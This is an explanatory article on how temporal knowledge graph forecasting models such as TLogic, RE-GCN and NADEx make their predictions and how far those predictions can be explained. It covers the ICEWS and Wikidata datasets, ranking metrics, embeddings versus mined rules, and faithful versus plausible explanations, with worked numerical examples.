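# Explaining the forecasts of temporal knowledge graph models: rules, paths and attention versus opaque embeddings

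## What do these models forecast, and what would count as an explanation?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each of which links two entities by a named relation, as in (Anna, born in, Paris). A temporal knowledge graph adds a time to every fact. Researchers build these graphs from news reports and encyclopedic databases, then train models on them to forecast which facts will hold next, such as who will consult whom or which club a footballer will play for. *TLogic* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) lists clinical decision support and supply chain management among the uses, and people who act on such forecasts usually want to know the reasons for them. Some models forecast with rules or chains of past events that a person can read, while others use embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

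### Facts and queries

Liu and colleagues use an example from ICEWS14, a dataset of political events from 2014: (Angela Merkel, consult, Barack Obama, 9 August 2014). Researchers call this fact a quadruple because it has four parts (subject, relation, object and time). Hiding the object turns the quadruple into a query, (Merkel, consult, ?, 9 August 2014). A forecasting model receives the query together with earlier events, scores each of the 7,128 entities in ICEWS14, and ranks them by score. It should rank the correct answer, Obama, at or near the top.

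Sometimes the missing part is the subject, as when asking who consulted Obama that day. Researchers add a copy of every fact with the subject and object swapped and the relation inverted, so the same model can answer these questions by predicting an object. The copy here is (Obama, consult⁻¹, Merkel, 9 August 2014), and the question becomes (Obama, consult⁻¹, ?, 9 August 2014). These copies also let a chain of events run through any fact in either direction.

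Researchers build a query of this form from an event that did occur, so a correct answer always exists, and the model is told in advance that Merkel will consult somebody on 9 August. *TKGB* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a new set of forecasting tests, includes a task without that help. Models had to distinguish subjects that would be active at a given time from once-prominent subjects that had become inactive, and most scored close to chance. A high score on the standard task therefore shows that a model is good at naming the other party to an event, but not that it can predict the event itself.

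### Forecasting and completion

Forecasting, also called extrapolation, means predicting events at a time later than all the data given to the model. Completion, or interpolation, means filling gaps within the period the data covers. To predict whom Merkel consulted on 9 August, a completion model can use a press conference on 10 August, but a forecasting model can use only events before the 9th. An explanation of its forecast can therefore cite only those earlier events.

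*Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning* (2023) describes two versions of forecasting. Suppose the test period begins on 1 August. In the single-step version, the model receives the true events of 1 to 8 August before it answers the Merkel query. In the multi-step version, it receives none of them and has to rely on its own uncertain predictions for those days. A rule that depends on the previous day's events can therefore use real events only in the single-step version.

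*TGB 2.0*, a benchmark of large temporal graphs (Gastinger, Huang and colleagues, 2024), cites an earlier evaluation study showing that papers had mixed single-step with multi-step results, computed metrics inconsistently and used different versions of the same dataset.

### The datasets

The table gives the sizes of the graphs that most of this research uses. The counts for ICEWS05-15 come from *Explainable Subgraph Reasoning for Forecasting on Temporal Knowledge Graphs* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model xERTE. The other counts come from *CountTRuCoLa* (Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2025), which presents a rule-based model of the same name. Totals include training, validation and test facts but not the mirrored copies.

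| Dataset | Facts | Entities | Relations | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 90,730 | 7,128 | 230 | 365 days |
| ICEWS18 | 468,558 | 23,033 | 256 | 303 days |
| ICEWS05-15 | 461,329 | 10,488 | 251 | 4,017 days |
| ICEWS, 1995–2022 | 15,513,446 | 87,856 | 391 | 10,224 days |
| GDELT | 2,278,405 | 7,691 | 240 | 2,975 quarter-hours |
| POLECAT | 1,779,610 | 150,931 | 16 | 1,826 days |
| YAGO | 201,089 | 10,623 | 10 | 188 years |
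| WIKI | 669,934 | 12,554 | 24 | 231 years |
| smallpedia | 550,376 | 47,433 | 283 | 125 years |
| wikidata | 9,856,203 | 1,226,440 | 596 | 2,025 years |

The first six datasets contain events. ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, covers protests, conflicts and diplomatic contacts, classified under CAMEO, a scheme scholars designed to study mediation. GDELT draws on world news in 15-minute intervals, so the version in the table spans only about a month. For POLECAT, language software processes news stories in seven languages and assigns each event one of 16 broad types. Any story it processes incorrectly becomes a false fact in the graph.

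The other four datasets mostly contain facts that hold for a period of time. YAGO combines Wikipedia with WordNet, a dictionary database, while WIKI, smallpedia and wikidata all come from Wikidata, a structured database that anyone can edit. A typical Wikidata entry has a start and an end, such as Lionel Messi playing for Paris Saint-Germain from August 2021 to July 2023. Forecasting models take facts dated to single points in time, so YAGO and WIKI repeat each such fact for every year of its span. Messi's entry would become three facts, for 2021, 2022 and 2023.

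Because of this copying, most of the test facts in smallpedia are repeats. Gastinger and colleagues found in *TGB 2.0* that 72 percent had already occurred with the same subject, relation and object, and 71 percent had held in the year just before. In POLECAT, 43 percent had occurred at some earlier time, but only 7 percent on the previous day. "It was true last year" is therefore a good forecast for most of smallpedia, and it completely explains the forecasts of a model that works that way. Forecasting and explaining the political events in POLECAT takes more than that.

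Researchers split every dataset by time, with the earliest facts for training and the latest for testing, but they have split the same data at different points. Han and colleagues train on 63,685 of the 90,730 facts in ICEWS14, while *CountTRuCoLa* uses a version with 74,845 training facts. Han and colleagues also use a different selection of facts from YAGO, with 73,151 facts compared with 201,089 in the *CountTRuCoLa* version. Scores from two papers on "ICEWS14" or "YAGO" are comparable only if the versions match.

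Fixed datasets have another weakness now that some forecasters are language models, whose training data may describe the events of 2014. This is one reason Zhang and colleagues built their newest test sets from GDELT events dated 28 August to 27 September 2026.

### Scoring a ranked list

Evaluators score a model by the rank it gives the correct answer to each query, averaged over queries in two ways. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer is among the top k.

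Take three queries for which a model puts the correct answer at ranks 1, 4 and 20:

- MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 1.30 / 3 ≈ 0.43
- Hits@1 = 1/3 ≈ 0.33
- Hits@3 = 1/3 ≈ 0.33
- Hits@10 = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

MRR depends mostly on the very top of the list. Raising the third answer from rank 20 to rank 10 would increase MRR only to 0.45, while raising the second answer from rank 4 to rank 1 would increase it to 0.68. The invented figures are close to real ones. Liu and colleagues report that TLogic has an MRR of 0.43 on ICEWS14, ranking the correct answer first for 34 percent of queries and in the top ten for 61 percent.

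Small choices in the evaluation procedure can change these numbers considerably. One is how to treat ties. Some evaluations give the correct answer the best rank among all entities with the same score, so a model that scored every entity equally would get a perfect MRR. Another is which entities to rank the correct answer against. Ranking all of the more than 1.2 million entities in wikidata for each query takes too long, so *TGB 2.0* uses a sample. It found that a purely random sample made the task too easy, and it draws first from entities that occur as objects of the query's relation.

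Suppose Merkel consulted both Obama and another person on 9 August. A model that ranks the other person first and Obama second has made no mistake. Evaluators therefore filter the list, deleting the other correct answers before they read off Obama's rank. The difficult part is deciding which answers count as correct.

Han and colleagues use a visit by Obama to show the problem with the static filtering in earlier work. The test fact is (Barack Obama, visit, India, 25 January 2015), and the training data contain (Barack Obama, visit, Germany, 18 January 2013). Static filtering ignores dates, so it removes Germany from the ranked answers because of the 2013 visit. A model that wrongly ranked Germany first and India second would then get rank 1. Time-aware filtering removes only the answers that are true at the time of the query. Obama was not visiting Germany on 25 January 2015, so Germany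 stays in, India's rank is 2, and the query contributes a reciprocal rank of 0.5 instead of 1.

Han and colleagues end their account of the example with a slip. They call the Germany fact false for the query date and then write that it "will be filtered out", but their own rule keeps it in. *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting with Neural ODE* (2021) adopts the same scheme and correctly describes it as removing only the facts that appear at the query time.

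### Forms an explanation can take

A ranked list with Obama at the top doesn't show why the model ranked him first. Researchers have proposed several kinds of explanation, which answer different questions.

A rule explains a forecast as an instance of what usually happens in similar cases. For the Merkel query, Liu and colleagues' model can use the rule that if one party has discussed something with another by telephone, the first will later consult the second. The rule has a confidence of 0.57, meaning that a consultation followed at some later date in about 57 percent of the past cases sampled.

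A path is a chain of particular events that connects the subject to the answer. One path behind the same forecast has three steps: Merkel expressed an intent to meet Obama on 2 May, she consulted him on 18 July, and he consulted her on 29 July. A reader can check whether each event took place.

Many forecasts draw on more than one chain. A weighted subgraph, a small piece of the graph in which each event has a numerical weight, is meant to show how much each event contributed to the forecast. For example, xERTE was used to predict whom the EU diplomat Catherine Ashton would visit on 9 November 2014, and its prediction was Oman. The event with the largest weight in its subgraph was from five days earlier, when she expressed intent to meet or negotiate with Oman.

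An explanation can also leave out the connections and list the most influential facts, ordered by how far each one moved the score on its own.

A counterfactual explanation is a set of past facts whose removal would change the forecast. This set can differ sharply from a list of influential facts. Merkel and Obama were in contact so often in the summer of 2014 that deleting any single event, such as the telephone call of 22 July, might leave Obama in first place. Each fact would then look unimportant by itself, although removing five or six together would put another name first. Such a result describes only the model and is not evidence that Merkel would have consulted someone else if she had not taken the call.

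### Built in, or added afterwards

A model is inherently interpretable if its own computation can be read as the explanation for its forecasts. In *CountTRuCoLa*, Gastinger and colleagues use the term to mean that a user can trace each forecast to the rules that fired, their confidence scores and the events that triggered them. When their model forecast whom a politician listed as Alexis T. would consult, the top candidate scored about 0.22. Most of that score came from one rule with a confidence of 0.17, which fired because of a single event four days earlier. The model used these same numbers to rank the candidate. The developers point out that they ran no user study, so they did not test whether people understand the numbers.

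A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a trained model. The method might delete past facts one by one and record how the score changes, or use a second model to write a one-sentence justification.

The boundary between the two is less clear than the terms suggest. Han and colleagues place xERTE among the models with a transparent mechanism because it ranks candidates by the weights in the subgraph it displays, but it computes those weights from embeddings. Gastinger and colleagues raise a similar objection to CognTKE, a newer model of this family, because users see subgraphs and weighted paths while key steps inside the model remain opaque.

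### Faithful or merely plausible

The terms "faithfulness" and "plausibility" recur throughout this research. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process and plausibility as how convincing it is to people, so an explanation can have either without the other.

Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure, because researchers can ask people. Han and colleagues asked 53 respondents about seven events. For each event, respondents saw four pieces of evidence, two that xERTE had weighted heavily and two that it had weighted lightly. They had to pick the most and least relevant pieces and rank all four. Their answers agreed with the model's weights 70.5 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the explanations look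 sensible, but it cannot establish that the heavily weighted events decided the forecasts, because the respondents were judging how well the evidence fitted the event and could not see the model's workings. Such results also depend on who is asked. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as relative to the user's knowledge and biases.

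Faithfulness requires a test on the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and requires a check that the explanation could fail. One such check is to use the explanation to predict what the model would do if something were changed, then make the change and see whether the prediction holds.

An explanation can be true and convincing without describing how the model made its forecast. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers the Merkel query by counting past consultations. It finds that she consulted Obama seven times and the next most frequent person five times, so it ranks Obama first. It uses no other relation. A separate program, written to make the forecast presentable, searches the history for a recent telephone call between the two and prints, "Merkel telephoned Obama on 22 July, and telephone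 calls are often followed by consultations." Both claims are true, and most readers would accept the explanation.

Deleting the telephone call from the history and rerunning the model leaves the count at seven to five and Obama in first place. Deleting three of the seven consultations instead puts the other person first. The printed explanation therefore included a fact that did not affect the forecast and omitted the consultations that determined it. An analyst who believed it would wrongly expect the forecast to change after Merkel's next telephone call to someone new. Many readers might find "seven earlier consultations against five" less satisfying as an explanation, but the analyst could have used it to predict what the model would do.

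## How does an embedding model make a forecast, and why is it hard to read?

An embedding model stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for every entity and every relation. It scores a candidate answer by doing arithmetic on these vectors. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until true facts score higher than false ones. Real models often use 200 numbers per vector, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

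### Scoring a fact without a date

DistMult, one of the simplest scoring formulas, multiplies the subject, relation and object vectors position by position and adds up the products. Take these invented vectors:

- Merkel: (1, 1)
- consult: (3, 2)
- Obama: (2, 1)
- François Hollande, president of France in 2014: (1, 2)

The two candidates for (Merkel, consult, ?) then score:

- Obama: 1 × 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 × 1 = 8
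- Hollande: 1 × 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 2 = 7

Obama comes first. Vectors that give the right order come from a long series of small corrections during training, each of which reduces a quantity called the loss. Lacroix, Obozinski and Usunier (2020), in *Tensor Decompositions for temporal knowledge base completion*, use this standard one:

loss = −score(correct answer) + log Σ exp(score(candidate))

The sum runs over all candidates. With only two candidates, scores of 8 and 7 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the training data contain the fact that Merkel consulted Obama. One correction with a step size of 0.1 moves Obama's vector to about (2.08, 1.05). It also moves Hollande's vector to about (0.92, 1.95), although the fact does not mention him. If the other two vectors stay fixed, the scores become 8.35 and 6.65.

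DistMult gives the same score when the subject and object are swapped, which matters little for "consult" but is wrong for "accuse". ComplEx, a variant of DistMult, fixes this by using complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It reverses the sign of the object's imaginary part before multiplying and keeps the real part of the result. With one-number vectors of 1 for the subject, i for the relation and i for the object, the score is i × (−i) = 1. Swapping the subject and object gives i × i = −1.

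### Adding the date

Lacroix and colleagues extend ComplEx by learning a vector for each date as well. Their model TNTComplEx also gives each relation two vectors, one for the part of its meaning that varies with time and one for the part that does not. As they point out, Malia and Sasha will always be the Obamas' daughters, while a person's occupation can change. The score is:

score = Re⟨s, pᵗ ⊙ t + p, ō⟩

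Here s and o are the subject and object vectors, t is the date vector, and pᵗ and p are the time-dependent and permanent relation vectors. ⊙ means multiplication position by position, and the angle brackets mean multiplying three vectors this way and adding up the results. The bar and "Re" are the two ComplEx steps described above.

In the running example, let "consult" have a permanent vector of (1, 1) and a time-dependent vector of (2, 1). If the vector for 9 August is (1, 1), the combined relation vector is (2, 1) + (1, 1) = (3, 2), and the scores are 8 and 7 as before. If a date in December has the vector (0, 2), the combined vector is (0, 2) + (1, 1) = (1, 3). Obama now scores 5 and Hollande 7, so the change of date vector has reversed their order without identifying any event as the reason.

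Lacroix and colleagues encourage consecutive dates to have similar vectors by adding a penalty for differences between them. The penalty raised MRR by more than 0.02 on ICEWS05-15.

TNTComplEx is a completion model. It can answer a query about 9 August if it has trained on other facts from that day, but it has no facts from which to learn a vector for a date after the training period. At best, the smoothness penalty would make that vector a copy of the last trained one. *CID-TKG* (Lei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes such models' poor generalisation to future dates to this dependence on explicit timestamps. A forecasting model needs to compute its vectors from the events leading up to the query.

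### From daily snapshots to a forecast

RE-GCN does this. In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning Based on Evolutional Representation Learning*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2021) divide the graph into snapshots, one for each day in the ICEWS data, and assume that a forecast depends only on the latest few. They used validation data to choose the number of snapshots, which was three for ICEWS14, six for ICEWS18, ten for ICEWS05-15 and one for GDELT. The ICEWS14 model therefore uses the events of 6, 7 and 8 August to answer the Merkel query of 9 August. It starts with trained vectors of 200 numbers each and updates them one day at a time.

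**Message passing within a day.** Each fact in the snapshot sends a "message", computed from its subject and relation, to its object. The model averages the incoming messages and combines the result with the object's own vector:

hₒˡ⁺¹ = f( (1/cₒ) Σ W₁(hₛˡ + rₜ) + W₂hₒˡ )

The vectors of the object, subject and relation are hₒ, hₛ and rₜ, and cₒ is the number of incoming facts. W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, tables of numbers that combine the entries of a vector. The function f keeps positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, and l counts the layers, or rounds. With two rounds, as on ICEWS14, facts about a neighbour's neighbour can also affect Obama's vector. If an entity has no facts that day, its vector passes only through a separate trained matrix.

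Suppose that on 8 August Merkel consulted Obama and Hollande telephoned him, and that the matrices leave vectors unchanged. The message from Merkel is (1, 1) + (3, 2) = (4, 3). If "telephone" has the vector (1, 2), the message from Hollande is (1, 2) + (1, 2) = (2, 4). The average of the two messages is (3, 3.5), and adding Obama's own vector, (2, 1), gives (5, 4.5).

**The update from one day to the next.** A gate then decides how much of the new result to keep:

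Hₜ = Uₜ ⊗ Gₜ + (1 − Uₜ) ⊗ Hₜ₋₁, where Uₜ = σ(W₄Hₜ₋₁ + b)

Hₜ contains the vectors of all entities after day t, and Gₜ is the output of message passing. W₄ and b are trained, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues call ⊗ a dot product, but the equation works only if ⊗ multiplies position by position. With a gate of 0.4 in both positions, Obama's new vector is 0.4 × (5, 4.5) + 0.6 × (2, 1) = (3.2, 2.4). The model then scales it to length 1, which gives (0.8, 0.6). The previous day's vectors enter the calculation twice, because they are also the starting point for message passing.

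Relations change from day to day too:

rₜ′ = [average of Hₜ₋₁ over the entities in r's facts on day t ; r], and Rₜ = GRU(Rₜ₋₁, Rₜ′)

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and a GRU is a standard network with its own gates. The vector for "consult" depends on everyone who took part in a consultation that day. A consultation between two ministers in Asia can therefore change the forecast for Merkel, even if she has never dealt with either of them.

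**Scoring the candidates.** The last step takes the vectors of Merkel and "consult" after 8 August and compares the result with every entity at once:

p = σ(Hₜ · ConvTransE(sₜ, rₜ))

ConvTransE is a small network that slides 50 trained filters along the two vectors and combines the results into one query vector. If the query vector is (2, 1) and Obama's vector is (0.8, 0.6), their dot product is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2, which σ converts to a score of 0.90. The model scores the other entities the same way and ranks them all by score.

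On the ICEWS datasets, training also uses facts in the entities' names, such as the type and country in "Police (Australia)". A penalty keeps each entity's changing vector within a set angle of a vector computed from these properties, so the model has some background knowledge before the first snapshot.

### Where the evidence disappears

All of this arithmetic can be inspected. In the DistMult example, Obama's score of 8 is the sum of 6 from the first position and 2 from the second. This accounts for the whole score exactly, but it explains nothing to an analyst because the first position does not stand for anything in particular. Swapping the two positions in every vector would leave all the scores unchanged, and so would doubling the first number of every entity and dividing the first number of every relation by four. The loss depends only on the scores, so it does not push training to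 put a recognisable property, such as being European, in any one position.

Experiments on graphs without dates suggest the same thing. *DINE* (2023) applied DeepWalk, a method for embedding the nodes of a graph, to an artificial graph made of known groups, and most positions in the resulting vectors did not match any single group. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) trained knowledge graph models repeatedly with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training. High-performing models made different predictions for individual facts and arranged their vectors very differently. Combining the models by vote helped only a little. If temporal models behave the same way, a meaning someone finds for position 17 in one trained copy's vectors will not carry over to another copy.

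Training can make the positions in an embedding easier to interpret. *Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) did this by adding a term to the loss that uses statistics on which entities occur together, and performance on other tasks remained comparable. But even with labelled positions, a user who learned that Obama scored highly on "Western head of government" would still not know which events had produced that value.

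Averaging the messages loses that information. In the RE-GCN example, messages of (4, 3) and (2, 4) gave an average of (3, 3.5). Messages of (1, 5) and (5, 2) from two different events would give the same average, so nobody could tell from Obama's vector which pair had occurred. The next round of message passing sends this vector on to other entities, and the gate blends it with the previous day's vector. By the time RE-GCN scores the candidates, the only trace of an event on 6 August is a change in numbers, called the hidden state, that later events have also changed.

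RE-GCN's hidden state includes only events from its three-day window, and all the events in the path quoted earlier for the Merkel forecast are older than that. They can affect the forecast only if the model was trained on them, in which case they helped to set its initial vectors and matrices, along with tens of thousands of other facts.

### Trained vectors and recent events

RE-GCN's forecasts therefore depend on both the snapshots it receives as input and the facts it was trained on. To test the effect of an event in the snapshots, a researcher can delete it, rerun the model and compare the rankings. Training facts aren't stored separately in the finished model, so measuring the effect of one directly requires retraining without it, and random variation between training runs can obscure the difference.

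Three experiments by Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each source matters, although they did not trace individual facts. They first removed the snapshots, leaving only trained vectors and the ConvTransE scorer. They then evaluated the full model with its vectors frozen at the end of the training period, so it received no later events. Finally, they supplied the true events up to each query. The table shows the MRR in each case. These scores are calculated without filtering out other correct answers, so they are lower than the filtered scores common in later papers.

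| Dataset | Trained vectors only | Snapshots up to the end of training | Snapshots up to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 0.315 | 0.378 | 0.415 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.306 |
| ICEWS05-15 | 0.303 | 0.383 | 0.464 |
| WIKI | 0.309 | 0.398 | 0.515 |
| YAGO | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.631 |
| GDELT | 0.191 | 0.192 | 0.193 |

On ICEWS14, a model that cannot distinguish dates reaches three quarters of the full model's MRR. The first column comes from a separately trained model, so the differences between columns are only approximate shares of the full MRR. The second and third columns differ mainly in whether the model has up-to-date events, which add 0.037 on ICEWS14 and 0.117 on WIKI. An explanation that listed only events from the past few days would omit much of what makes these forecasts accurate.

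On GDELT, the snapshots make almost no difference to accuracy, though they may still change individual rankings. Of the 50 most frequent entities in the dataset, 28 are general terms such as "police" or "government" with no country attached. Li and colleagues suggest that this explains the result, since it is hard to predict what an unspecified government will do next.

Queries about inactive subjects show the effect of training more directly. In 19.8 percent of the ICEWS18 validation queries, the subject had not interacted with anyone in the previous six days. RE-GCN still put the correct answer in its top three for 35.2 percent of these queries. Li and colleagues attribute this to the initial vectors and the background facts about each entity. Such forecasts can't be explained by citing a recent event involving the subject.

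Where recent events do exist, a plausible link between an event and the forecast doesn't show that the model relied on that event. Li and colleagues present a case in which RE-GCN correctly named Fiji as the answer to a query about New Zealand's diplomatic cooperation. New Zealand had hosted a visit from Fiji two days earlier, and they describe the case as showing a pattern in which a visit leads to cooperation. Their account is plausible, but they report no test in which they removed the visit, and the trained vectors of the two countries might have put Fiji first without it.

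### Designs from 2026

Newer models add components to this design, and some of these make part of the evidence visible. *CHE-TKG* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents its model as a successor to this line of work. The model begins with a recurrent stage much like RE-GCN's, covering three snapshots, and then builds two more graphs. For the Merkel query, the first would contain everyone she had consulted before, without the dates. The second would contain up to ten facts selected with rules from TLogic, such as her recent telephone calls, each with the time that had passed since. A separate network processes each graph and scores the candidates, and each candidate's final score is the sum of its two scores.

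In one ICEWS14 query, the task is to predict whom India's head of government would praise or endorse on 1 December 2014. The correct answer, an entity named "Employee (India)", ranked third on the rule-selected graph with 5.1435 points and fourth on the graph of past partners with 4.3710. Adding the two scores gave it 9.5145 points and put it first. This split makes the forecast easier to read because it shows exactly how much each graph's score contributed. A user can also look up the selected facts, which average fewer than nine per query.

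Below that level, the forecast is as hard to read as RE-GCN's. Each of the two scores comes from vectors that have already passed through the recurrent stage, so neither reflects only the facts in its own graph. Removing that stage lowers MRR on ICEWS14 from 0.519 to 0.448. The model also merges the facts selected for all queries of the same date into shared graphs, so facts selected for other queries can influence Merkel's. For about 4 percent of the test queries, the rules retrieve no facts. Lei and colleagues list limited interpretability as a weakness because they cannot say which parts of the two graphs contribute most.

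Diffusion models take a different approach and generate a vector for the answer. NADEx, introduced by Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Aware Diffusion Process for Temporal Knowledge Graph Extrapolation*, adds random noise to the correct answer's vector during training:

oₘ = √ᾱₘ · o + √(1 − ᾱₘ) · ε

The number ᾱₘ sets how much of the original remains at noise level m, and ε is random. If ᾱₘ is 0.64 and ε is (−1, 0.5), Obama's (2, 1) becomes 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.6 × (−1, 0.5) = (1, 1.1). A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to recover the original vector using the subject's past events. To make a forecast, the model starts from noise alone, produces a vector and ranks the entities by how well their vectors match it. NADEx also trains on wrong answers, using the average vector of the other correct answers from the same day.

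The output is still a list of names and numbers. For a query about China on 3 December 2014, NADEx gave the Maldives, the correct answer, a score of 0.534 and Taavi Rõivas, then prime minister of Estonia, 0.167. Gan and colleagues show no events that explain either score. Because the model starts from random noise, the same query can produce slightly different scores on a second run unless the developers fix the noise, and an explanation of one run may not fit the other.

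*Denoising the Future* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces FreqDiff, a model built on the same principle. It adds a Fourier transform, which separates slow from fast variation in a sequence. The model averages the vectors of the subject's past events and uses the result to strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. A second transform, used in training, runs along the 200 positions of the answer's vector, where "fast" and "slow" do not refer to time. The paper illustrates the model's workings with a heat map of frequencies against vector positions, neither of which corresponds to an event that an analyst could check.

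Gan and colleagues count it as a strength that FreqDiff can combine a noisy history without an explicit rule for each query. But when no rule covers a query, the person who has to act on the forecast has no rule to inspect.

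## How are temporal rules mined and turned into a forecast?

A rule-based model stores what it has learned as a list of rules, each with a confidence. A rule's body gives the facts to look for, and its head gives the fact that tends to hold when the body does. In the telephone rule behind the Merkel forecast, the body is "A discussed something with B by telephone" and the head is "A will consult B". Programs called rule miners extract these rules from data. Specialists could write them by hand, but Liu and colleagues point out that specialists often can't state the conditions for an event precisely enough.

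### Rules without dates

The methods come from miners for knowledge graphs without dates. In 2013, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, in *AMIE*, introduced a program that mines rules from millions of facts in a few minutes. They give this example of the kind of rule they want:

motherOf(m, c) ∧ marriedTo(m, f) ⇒ fatherOf(f, c)

The letters are variables and ∧ means "and", so the rule means that the husband of a child's mother is probably the child's father. AMIE starts with a short, general rule, adds one condition at a time and measures how well each version fits the graph.

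The usual measure is standard confidence, the share of a rule's predictions that the graph contains. Suppose a rule predicts the fathers of 100 children. In the graph, 60 of the children have the predicted father, 10 have a different one and 30 have none recorded. The standard confidence is 60/100 = 0.60, which counts the 30 missing facts as errors. Galárraga and colleagues object that a missing fact may still be true. Their measure leaves out the children with no recorded father, which gives 60/70 = 0.86.

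Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2019), in *Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, work in the opposite direction, with a program called AnyBURL that generalises from particular facts to rules. In their example, Ed speaks Dutch and is married to Lisa, who was born in Amsterdam. Replacing Ed and Lisa with variables gives the rule that people married to someone born in Amsterdam speak Dutch, with an illustrative confidence of 82 percent. Ed also lives in the Netherlands, where the language is Dutch. Replacing every name in that path with a variable gives the broader rule that people speak the language of the country they live in. AnyBURL keeps both kinds of rule.

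Finding every case that fits a long rule takes a lot of computation, so AnyBURL estimates a rule's confidence from a sample of 500 cases. It also adds 5 to the denominator to penalise rules with little evidence. A rule that was right in 3 of 4 cases gets 3/9 = 0.33 instead of 0.75, while one that was right in 750 of 1,000 stays at about 0.75.

### Adding time

According to Gastinger and colleagues, StreamLearner (Omran, Wang and Wang, 2019) was the first method for learning temporal rules on knowledge graphs. It mines rules without dates from an initial stretch of data, then makes a separate version of each rule for different time gaps between its body and head. "A consults B two days after telephoning" and "A consults B three days after telephoning" would be different rules with their own confidences. As new data arrive, StreamLearner updates these confidences, giving more weight to recent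 evidence.

*MTLearn* (Wang, Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2024) describes two limitations of this approach. All the facts in a rule's body must have the same date, so no rule can combine an expression of intent in May with a consultation in July to predict another consultation in August. StreamLearner also fixes the form of every rule using the initial stretch of data, so it can't add a rule for a pattern that appears only later.

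MTLearn runs a miner for undated rules on every short window of the data. It first adds the date to each relation's name, so that "telephone on day 1" and "telephone on day 2" become two different relations and the miner can treat the window as an ordinary graph. Afterwards, MTLearn converts the day numbers in the mined rules into time gaps. If a rule has a confidence of 1.0 in one window and 0.5 in another, one of MTLearn's scoring options gives it the average, 0.75.

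TLogic learns temporal rules directly from dated facts, without a separate miner for undated rules. Its method resembles AnyBURL's path sampling but follows events backward in time.

### Walking backward from an event

To learn rules about consultations, TLogic picks one consultation at random from the training data. In an invented example, it picks (Hollande, consult, Matteo Renzi, 20 May), in which the French president consults the Italian prime minister. TLogic then tries to get from Renzi back to Hollande through earlier events. For a rule with one event in its body, it must do this in a single step. It collects all the facts from before 20 May that link Renzi to Hollande and chooses one, such as (Renzi, discuss by telephone⁻¹, Hollande, 18 May), the mirrored copy of a fact in which Hollande telephoned Renzi.

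For longer rules, the walk takes two or three steps, each starting from the entity the previous step reached. The step after the consultation must go to an earlier day, and later steps may stay on the same day or go further back. TLogic doesn't allow the walk to go straight back along the fact it has just used, because that would produce redundant rules. The last step must return to Hollande, closing the cycle. If no available fact leads back to him, TLogic abandons the walk and tries another.

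When several facts are available for a step, TLogic favours those closest in time to the previous one:

P(fact) = exp(−d) / Σ exp(−d′)

Here d is the number of days between the fact and the previous one in the walk, and the sum runs over all available facts. If three facts are 1, 2 and 10 days older, their probabilities are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0001. Liu and colleagues chose this weighting because related events tend to happen close together. The weighting gave an MRR of 0.4373 on the ICEWS14 validation data, compared with 0.4312 when every available fact was equally likely.

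TLogic repeats the procedure 200 times for every relation and every rule length from one to three. Sampling each relation separately ensures that rare relations get rules too. More walks find more rules, but MRR rose from 0.3906 with 10 walks to 0.4324 with 100, and only to 0.4373 with 200. Learning all the rules for ICEWS14 took three minutes on a machine with eight processors.

### From a walk to a rule

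TLogic turns a completed walk into a rule by replacing the entities and dates with variables and putting the events in chronological order. The Hollande walk becomes:

(E₁, consult, E₂, T₂) ← (E₁, discuss by telephone, E₂, T₁), with T₁ < T₂

The arrow points from the body to the head. The rule keeps only the relations, the order of the events and the condition that the same two parties take part in both. It no longer contains Hollande, Renzi or the two-day gap between the call and the consultation, so it also applies to Merkel, who telephoned Obama 18 days before consulting him.

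If an entity occurs more than once in a walk, TLogic uses the same variable for it each time. The three-step path quoted earlier for the Merkel forecast fits this rule:

(E₁, consult, E₂, T₄) ← (E₁, express intent to meet, E₂, T₁) ∧ (E₂, consult⁻¹, E₁, T₂) ∧ (E₁, consult⁻¹, E₂, T₃), with T₁ ≤ T₂ ≤ T₃ < T₄

In words, E₁ expresses an intent to meet E₂, then consults E₂, and then E₂ consults E₁. After that, E₁ tends to consult E₂ again. Without the repeated variables, the events could involve four different parties.

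Some rules involve a third party. In one that Liu and colleagues report, with a confidence of 0.750, E₁ gives military aid to E₂, and E₃ then expresses an intention to protect E₂. The rule predicts that E₁ will later give military aid to E₃.

### Estimating a rule's confidence

A grounding of a rule's body is a set of actual dated facts that fits its variables. Merkel's call to Obama on 22 July is one grounding of the telephone rule's body. TLogic calculates the rule's confidence by dividing two counts:

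confidence = body groundings with the head at a later date / all body groundings

TLogic draws 500 samples and removes duplicates, rather than counting every grounding in the graph. Suppose this leaves 400 distinct telephone calls, and for 228 of them the caller later consulted the other party. The confidence is then 228/400 = 0.57, as quoted earlier. If the 400 cases were independent, the standard error would be about 0.025, so the third decimal place in a published confidence means little.

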